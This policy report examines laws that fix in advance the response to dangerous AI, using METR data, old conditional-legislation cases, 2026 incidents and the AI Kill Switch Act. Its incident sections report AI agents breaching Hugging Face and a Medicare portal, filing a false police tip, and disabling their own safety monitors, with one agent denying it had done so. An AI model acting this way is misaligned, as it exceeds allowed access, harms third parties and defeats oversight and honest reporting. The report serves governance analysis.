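# Laws and red lines that fix the response to dangerous AI in advance

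## The speed gap and the idea of deciding in advance

Governments usually legislate after a danger has shown itself. An accident or a discovery leads to hearings, a bill and a vote, and then an agency spends months writing detailed rules. Some lawmakers, companies and researchers want to decide in advance what a government or a developer will do if an AI system gains a specified ability or causes a specified kind of harm. Their proposals include statutes with a built-in condition, emergency powers to shut systems down, published company policies, and treaties that take effect at a threshold. All of these depend on a *trigger*, the condition that sets off the agreed response.

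Deciding in advance is meant to address the *decision-speed gap*, the difference between how fast an AI system can act or improve and how fast an institution can decide and respond. An AI system can do damage within hours, and the best systems improve markedly within months, while a parliament or a treaty conference may need years to reach a decision.

### What a doubling time of 3.6 months implies

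METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to the agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

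*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November. The horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The strongest models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If *d* is about 3.6 and a law takes 24 months to pass, there are 6.7 doublings in that time, and the best systems are about 100 times further along METR's measure when the law takes effect than when it was drafted. A legal definition that officials update once a year falls 3.3 doublings behind between updates, a factor of about 10. These results depend heavily on *d*. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, which reduces the two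 factors to about 13 and a little under 4. Even at that pace, the best systems would be well ahead of the ones the drafters described by the time the law takes effect.

The time horizon is an uncertain guide to danger. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can run by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear success criterion. Horizons differ greatly in other domains. A researcher writing for METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which the AI must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Individual measurements are also rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25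 minutes.

Completing tasks 100 times as long does not make a system 100 times as dangerous. METR's tasks do not measure whether a system pursues harmful ends or has access to something it could damage. Succeeding half the time also does not make a system fit to take over a person's work. The same METR author notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. An attacker who can easily try again may accept a much lower rate.

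Horizons look far shorter on the work that staff inside AI companies hand over to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI with estimates on METR's scale. At 80% success, the METR-scale estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively. OpenAI's results vary by kind of task. Its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

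A constant discount like this would not change the calculation, because a quantity 40 times smaller that doubles at the same pace still grows a hundredfold in two years. A stronger objection is Naam's other finding that, between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that continues, the factor of 100 holds only for work with checkable answers. Writing software and breaking into it both have checkable answers, which is reason enough for a legislature to take the number seriously.

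### Laws that wait for a fact

Legislatures had to decide how to respond to future events long before computers existed. *Conditional legislation* is passed in advance, but its main effect begins only when a stated fact turns out to be true. American and British judges approved it in three nineteenth-century cases about trade and colonial administration.

In March 1809 the United States Congress banned imports from British and French ports. The ban expired on 1 May 1810. On the same day, according to Quimbee's *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*, Congress passed an act that would revive the ban against Britain or France if the President proclaimed within the next year that the other country had changed its position in a specified way. The President issued his proclamation on 2 November 1810, and the ban revived on 2 February 1811. In *The Aurora v. United States* (1813), a dispute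 over the cargo of the brig *Aurora*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a legislature may make the revival of an act depend on a future event, and may direct that a proclamation make the event known.

In 1892, *Field v. Clark* extended the idea from laws triggered by an event to laws triggered by the President's assessment. The tariff act of 1890 required the President to suspend the duty-free entry of sugar, coffee and a few other goods from any country whose duties on American products he found unreasonable. Marshall Field & Co. and other importers challenged the act and lost. According to LexPlug's *Field v. Clark*, Congress may let the President determine whether a particular fact or contingency exists when a statute's operation depends on it.

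The fullest reasoning comes from British India. An act of 1869 removed the Garo Hills district from the ordinary courts and allowed the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal to extend the same arrangement to neighbouring hill districts by public notice, which he did in 1871. Five years later, a court set up under the arrangement convicted a man named Burah of murder. The High Court at Calcutta ruled four to three that it could hear his appeal. The majority held that the extension was void because the legislature had unlawfully handed its own power to an official. The Privy Council in London, then the empire's final court of appeal, reversed that decision in 1878 in *Her Majesty The Queen v. Burah*. It held that the legislature had exercised its own judgment about the place, the persons and the powers, and had merely done so conditionally. The court concluded that "The conditions having been fulfilled,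 the legislation is now absolute."

Under the same judgment, the Indian legislature could not have created a new body and given it general power to make laws. This limit separates conditional legislation from an open-ended grant of power to an agency. Lawmakers who instruct an agency to keep AI safe have not decided when it must act or what it must do. In a conditional law they decide both, and an official only has to determine whether the condition has been met.

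In practice the two overlap. The Lieutenant-Governor could extend the 1869 act if and when he thought it desirable, so the "condition" in *Burah* was little more than his own opinion. American courts later gave the distinction less weight. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* explains that in 1928 the Supreme Court still reasoned in terms of contingencies when it allowed the President to set tariff rates that would equalise production costs at home and abroad. That case established the "intelligible principle" test, and Ballotpedia's *Field v. Clark* treats the 1892 decision as a forerunner of it. Since 1928, apart from a short period in the 1930s, the Court has upheld very broad grants of power. An American legislature that wants to write a trigger into an AI law therefore faces little difficulty over delegation. Choosing how much to settle in the text is harder, because somebody will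 have to decide the rest later, in a hurry.

### Kinds of trigger

A *capability trigger* depends on what a system can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. An *incident trigger* depends on an event that has happened. Only a capability trigger can set off a response before the first harm, but someone must design and run a test to show that the system has the capability. It is easier to prove that an incident has happened.

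In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky worked through a capability trigger in detail. His example is a model that can advise a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The experiment that would settle whether a model can do this would give people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, give a second group everything except the model, and see who succeeds. Nobody can run it, because success would mean a released weapon. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, but such trials are slow and expensive.

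When Karnofsky wrote, most testers used simpler tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology. A poor score suggests that the model is still far from the capability that would trigger a response, although it may do better with different prompts, further training or better tools. A good score does not establish that the model has the capability, partly because it may have memorised similar problems. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest that the capability is near.

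Triggers also differ in how people establish that the condition has been met. A *measured trigger* depends on a number or a recorded event, such as a test score, a quantity of computing power or a count of deaths. A *judged trigger* requires a finding by an official, a panel or a court. Karnofsky's "substantial chance" is a judged capability trigger. *Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system pursues ends its developer or operator did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. A statute that applied whenever a developer suffered a loss of control would contain a judged incident trigger, since people could argue during the event over what "readily" means.

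Numerical thresholds look firmer than triggers that rely on someone's judgment, but METR's experience suggests some caution. If a statute had set its threshold at a time horizon of eight hours, the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would have been below it, while the error bars extended far above it. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and by November it had a new suite with longer tasks, for which the human times are mostly estimates. A law tied to such a number would have to name the version of the test, and the test may need replacing just as models approach the threshold. A trigger that relies on judgment copes better with such changes, but it also gives the person responsible for the finding room to avoid making it.

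A *red line* is a limit that parties agree in advance must not be crossed, whether or not they also agree on a consequence. A declaration that no AI system may copy itself onto outside computers without permission is a red line. If the parties also agree that a named authority will respond to a violation with an *emergency order*, a government's binding instruction to slow, suspend, withdraw or shut down a system, they have decided the response in advance. Otherwise, they have only recorded their shared disapproval, and will start debating what to do after somebody crosses the line.

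### The argument for deciding now

The argument for deciding in advance has three premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true: the danger may come faster than people can deliberate, people can foresee its form well enough to describe it, and those in charge later will carry out what others decided earlier.

Both the doubling time and evidence on AI research itself support the premise about speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its central result, which is that capabilities there are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. "RSI" stands for *recursive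 self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A serious weakness of the finding is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and researchers at both organisations remain unsure how to interpret what they saw.

Some evidence points the other way. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, its staff found none of them good enough, although the best model came close. Dangers that depend on open-ended scientific judgment may therefore arrive more slowly than those that consist of code. But the premise is only that danger *may* develop faster than people can deliberate, and the evidence is sufficient to support that.

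The same arithmetic shows why deciding in advance helps. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at some horizon *L*. If lawmakers start work only when they see a warning, and need 24 months, they must treat *L*/100 as the warning, a level at which few voters or colleagues would see anything to fear. If the response is already law and only a test remains, the trigger can be set close to *L*, because an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks and the horizon grows by about 9% in two weeks. Two weeks is too long for an incident that unfolds in hours, so the trigger for such an incident has to be something an official can confirm the same day.

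The premise that dangers can be foreseen holds better for some dangers than for others. Karnofsky could describe the weapons adviser in a sentence when, in his view, even the best models probably lacked the ability, but turning that sentence into a test was difficult. Incident triggers ease the problem, because lawmakers can describe mass casualties or a disabled power grid without knowing how an AI system would cause them. However, these triggers take effect only after some or all of the harm has occurred. A list of capabilities will miss any kind of danger that nobody has thought of, and a general clause written to cover such dangers comes close to the open-ended grant of power that conditional legislation was supposed to replace.

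Deciding in advance assumes that somebody will carry the decision out, and the law only partly helps with this. In *Burah* the Privy Council said that the official's acts drew their whole force from the statute, so no new vote was needed. But in all three of the old cases nothing happened until an official issued a proclamation or a notice, and an official who prefers not to act can find that the condition hasn't been met. Governments have often broken promises of this kind when the time came to keep them, usually because the burden of keeping them had become visible by then and the people who would bear it had organised.

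Deciding in advance also has a political advantage, because people who disagree about whether AI is close to being dangerous can still agree on what should happen if it is. Karnofsky makes this point about *if-then commitments*, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Those who expect the capability soon get protection, and those who never expect it give up little beyond the cost of testing. The sceptics may give up more than this, though, because the trigger has to be set below the dangerous level of capability to leave time for a response. The lower it is set, the more likely they are to face restrictions on models that would have harmed no one.

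### Too early to write it down, or too late to wait

An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, raised the main objection during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to write and follow safety plans. The article favoured tripwires agreed in advance but argued that it was premature to put particular ones into law, because too little was known about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and how to reduce the risk. A bad definition in a statute is hard to remove, and it may burden harmless systems for years while failing to cover a dangerous one.

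The same article also contains the counterargument that legislators may finish too late if they wait until a model crosses a tripwire and then need another 24 months to act. As a compromise, the author proposed passing the framework immediately, requiring companies to make and honour commitments, and offering guidance on the content of those commitments without mandating it.

That compromise answers the objection but has a drawback. Guidance is easy to revise, which matters when a yearly update already lags by a factor of 10. But where the content stays open, the decision that was meant to be settled calmly in advance is instead made under pressure, by a company with a product to release or an official answering to a minister. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by fixing the parts that do not go out of date, such as who must test, who receives the results, what powers exist and how quickly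 they apply. The objection applies much less to those parts than to a numerical threshold, which lawmakers can give a named body the duty of revising.

### Five questions

Whether a particular scheme would work depends on its details, which can be examined by asking five questions. The American import ban of 1810 can serve as a test case.

1. **What is the condition?** Britain or France had to change its position on trade in the way that Congress had specified.
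2. **Who finds that it is met, and from what information?** The President did, relying on whatever he could learn of the intentions of two foreign governments at war with each other.
3. **What follows?** A ban whose terms Congress had already written and tested came back into force.
4. **How fast?** Three months passed between the proclamation and the revival of the ban.
5. **Who can stop it?** The President could have withheld the proclamation, Congress could have repealed the act, and the courts could have struck it down, as the claimant of the *Aurora*'s cargo asked them to do.

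## How long governments took to act on the AI incidents of 2026

Five events between June and October 2026 show how quickly institutions respond to AI systems. In four of them, an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself with software tools) did something its developer had not intended. In the fifth, the US government cut off access to two new models.

The time between an event and the response to it has three parts. The *detection delay* runs from the event until the developer notices it. The *reporting delay* runs from then until a government hears of it. The *decision delay* runs from then until somebody with authority acts.

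### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in an isolated computing environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results reflect the models' full ability. In July, agents in one of these tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in.

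OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July. The agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines within 13 hours of their first foothold. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack started on 9 July and that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI, which had developed the model involved. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July its staff connected the alert with the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containment. The company made the incident public on 21 July. Its account of the initial response mentions Hugging Face, a software supplier, outside lawyers, a security firm and two research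 organisations, but no government agency. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, on its own authority. The breach led to a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act.

OpenAI took nine days to detect the breach, counting from 11 July. But its staff had seen earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they took it offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

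OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The 23-day gap between the June alert and the containment therefore came mostly from slow decisions inside the company. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these records. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and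 retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing earlier agent runs after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The team had written it up internally by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI has since said it meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full report, and has conceded that it should have shared its early findings.

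The message then moved slowly through the government. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on 15 September, the agency confirmed that the weakness was real and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

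*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that by 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. None of these steps restrained an AI system, but an emergency order would have had little to stop, since the intrusion had ended in June. The late disclosure did delay repairs to the portal. OpenAI had known about the hole for at least 29 days before its email, and during that time the government agency that owned the system had not heard about it. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September.

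### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was generating example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

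*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip was sent, and published its own account two days later. If it discovered the tip after 18 September, it took less than three weeks to report it. Anthropic also briefed the White House on this and other cases involving American public bodies, and began changing its training. The police publicly called on technology companies to prevent such submissions. The harm was trivial, but detection took at least as long as in the Medicare case, where the agent had broken into a government server.

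### The agents that switched off their monitors

On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the systems meant to catch them misbehaving. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat application. On 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

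OpenAI published these cases 17 and 14 days after they happened, including the time it took to detect them. The company did not consider them its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI could not determine whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had some tendency to evade monitoring.

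OpenAI's October reports came much faster than its Medicare disclosure. By then the company had come under pressure because outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German software wiki. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, as described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). At that point it had known about the Medicare breach for at least 24 days and had still not told Australia. The faster October reports suggest that public embarrassment can shorten a reporting delay, though OpenAI still chose what to publish and when.

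### The export controls of June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners received it, for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The directive was formally a licence requirement, but it worked as an emergency order withdrawing the models worldwide.

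Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the government's concern. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration later said it feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. This fear stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, producing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The administration also maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

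The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security traces this kind of power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and says Commerce had used it fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), applying it to the mere use of an AI model was unprecedented.

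Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay mainly questions whether using the model counts as an export. Users receive answers to their prompts but not the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer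 can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that on 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to withdraw the order, arguing that it might help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether other available models had the same capability, what would justify lifting the restriction, and who would decide. Legion Legaltech,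 a company, sued on 23 June.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" with Anthropic, but reserved the right to change the terms. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter, which blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's figures, but also blocks more harmless requests.

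The government issued the order only three days after the release, without a new law, a hearing or a trigger agreed beforehand. But the evidence for acting looks thin. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic is the company under the order, so it has a stake in these results, although it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The administration could argue that Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and that a government that waits for complete evidence about such a model may act too late.

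A pre-agreed trigger could have shown whether this decision was justified and when to reverse it, but it would not have made the decision faster. For example, going by Anthropic's evidence, a capability trigger that required a jailbroken model to do clearly more than existing tools would not have been met. Anthropic is now drafting a scale of this kind with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A trigger based on this scale would still be a judged trigger, and the government would be judging companies by a scale that companies had proposed.

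### Which delay a trigger can shorten

| Event | Detection delay | Reporting delay | Decision and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9 days from the first compromise | 1 day, to public disclosure | OpenAI began containment at once and stopped the model 5 days later |
| Medicare breach | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 9 days to reach the Prime Minister's office; taskforce and review |
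| Philadelphia tip | More than 2 months | Less than 3 weeks | Police checked their records; Anthropic changed its training |
| Disabled monitors | At most 17 and 14 days, including reporting | Included in detection | No government order known |
| Export controls | Not applicable | Amazon's findings reached the government by 12 June | Order 3 days after release, lifted 18 days later |

A trigger written into law acts directly on the decision delay. It can also shorten the reporting delay if the law obliges developers to report the triggering event by a deadline. In the Medicare case, 92 days passed between the breach and the day the Prime Minister's office heard of it. If a statute had required OpenAI to report unauthorised access to a government system within three days, and the agency to pass the report on the same day, the office would have known by about 15 August instead of 19 September.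 That would have cut the delay by 35 days to 57, almost all of which was the time taken to detect the breach.

A trigger cannot take effect until someone notices the event. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a different incident had prompted it to look back. The remedy for slow detection is a duty that always applies, such as monitoring agents while they work and reviewing their records within a fixed period.

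The Hugging Face case is different, because people had seen the warning signs and judged that they could carry on. A rule set in advance, suspending the test after any unauthorised internet access until a senior person cleared it, would have applied from 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. Such a rule would interrupt research even when the cause turned out to be harmless, but that seems acceptable for a test that is supposed to run offline.

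The wording matters just as much for the disabled monitors. A trigger that depended on an agent's intention to escape oversight would have left OpenAI and any regulator arguing, because OpenAI itself could not tell what the intention was. If the trigger had instead required a record that an agent had switched off a monitor without authorisation, it would have been met on 3 October. That wording would also have covered an event with no outside victim, which a trigger based on harm would miss.

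The government also needs a legal power that fits the incident. Export controls apply when technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. The government could use them to pull a commercial product from the market within hours, but they are poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach, where most of the damage came from a model that only a few OpenAI staff used.

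## The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their models down. It would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power to order a company to use them. Congress has not passed the bill.

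A kill switch, or emergency shutdown system, lets an organisation quickly stop a process that it believes is contributing to a harmful event. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process once they detect hazardous conditions. Under the bill, the government can order a shutdown only after a cabinet member determines that something has gone wrong, so its power to act depends heavily on how the bill defines the events that qualify.

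### Which companies and models it covers

An AI system is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing U.S. cloud computing price, as the Secretary determines it. A company is a "covered entity" if it runs such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

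Computing power is a rough guide to danger, and the amount of it that a threshold in dollars allows also changes with market prices. If cloud prices halve, a developer can do twice as much computation before reaching $100 million. The bill does not specify whether the Secretary should use current prices or those at the time of training. If the Secretary used current prices, an existing model could drop out of coverage merely because computing had become cheaper.

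The revenue threshold causes a bigger problem. A company must earn the $500 million "from such technology", which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes to mean revenue from the covered system itself. On this reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 when the Commerce Department acted in June, because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue and Fable 5 had earned nothing in 2025. Even a very successful model would stay outside the bill until the January after its release, and by then its developer may have replaced it. The Secretary could add up the revenue from all of a company's large models, but the bill's wording would give a company a good argument against an order made on that basis.

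The Secretary could close such gaps by rule. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, the need to cover work relevant to national security, and how developers release model weights. It is sensible to make a named official responsible for revising the numbers, but a year is a long interval when METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

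Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department through which the Secretary would act, would also decide which incidents count. The bill's text does not give CISA that power. The duty to update covers only companies and systems, so Congress would have to pass another law to correct a mistake in the definition of an incident.

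### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means any of these events:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
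4. A loss-of-control scenario.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or other high stakes, altering operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of loss of control because it applies even if the developer could stop the system at any moment.

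None of the four applies to events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. The bill requires that red-teaming take place in a controlled environment and simulate real-world conditions, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

### From report to order to appeal

A company must report a covered incident to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary does not have to wait for the report. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto, the Secretary may determine that an incident has occurred and order the company to take proportionate action. The Secretary has no deadline for making this determination and may choose to do nothing even after finding that an incident has occurred.

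An order can require a company to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the system down completely. The bill also lists milder steps, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must consider these when writing the rules on what companies have to be able to do. The Secretary could probably order them too, since the wording on orders is open-ended, but a company may not be ready to carry them out unless the rules have required it to prepare.

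In an opinion article, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu describes the response as graduated: "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do" (Lieu, 2026). The Act's text requires a proportionate response but no particular sequence, so a Secretary who considered a full shutdown proportionate could order one on the first day.

A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance through audits, data from the system or inspections. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but has no deadline for doing so.

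The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company could be shut down for a week before it learns the result. It also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order. The bill doesn't require the company to complete the petition process first, and it doesn't prevent the court from suspending the order while it considers the case.

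The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition under which the Secretary must lift it. As in the June episode, a company would have to guess what would satisfy the government, although it could argue in court that the order was no longer proportionate.

The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for violating its general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty. At $20 million a day, a company that earned $500 million a year from a model would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. But a model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns more each day than the maximum fine, so defying an order could cost the company less than shutting the model down. The Secretary can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court for other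 relief.

Another clause weakens the penalties by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but much less so for a shutdown mechanism that fails during an emergency, when the penalties matter most. The company could plausibly blame a technical defect and have a month to repair it without penalty.

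The reporting limit would have made a modest difference in 2026. OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to Washington, and the bill doesn't require the company or the department to inform the victim. It also exempts non-public information in such reports from freedom-of-information requests. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act has a seven-day limit, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), a commentary on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

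### What would set it off

The table shows how the Act's wording would apply to the incidents of 2026, assuming that each system and company met the coverage tests.

| Covered incident | Minimum harm | What the Secretary would have to judge | Closest event of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | None | Whether something interfered or the shutdown simply failed | No clear case |
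| Unintended conduct with serious consequences | 10 deaths or $100 million | What caused the harm and how much it cost | No clear case |
| Concealment from a monitor | None | Whether the system hid something | Agents that disabled their monitors |
| Loss-of-control scenario | None | Whether the system pursued an unintended goal | Disabled monitors, possibly the Medicare breach |

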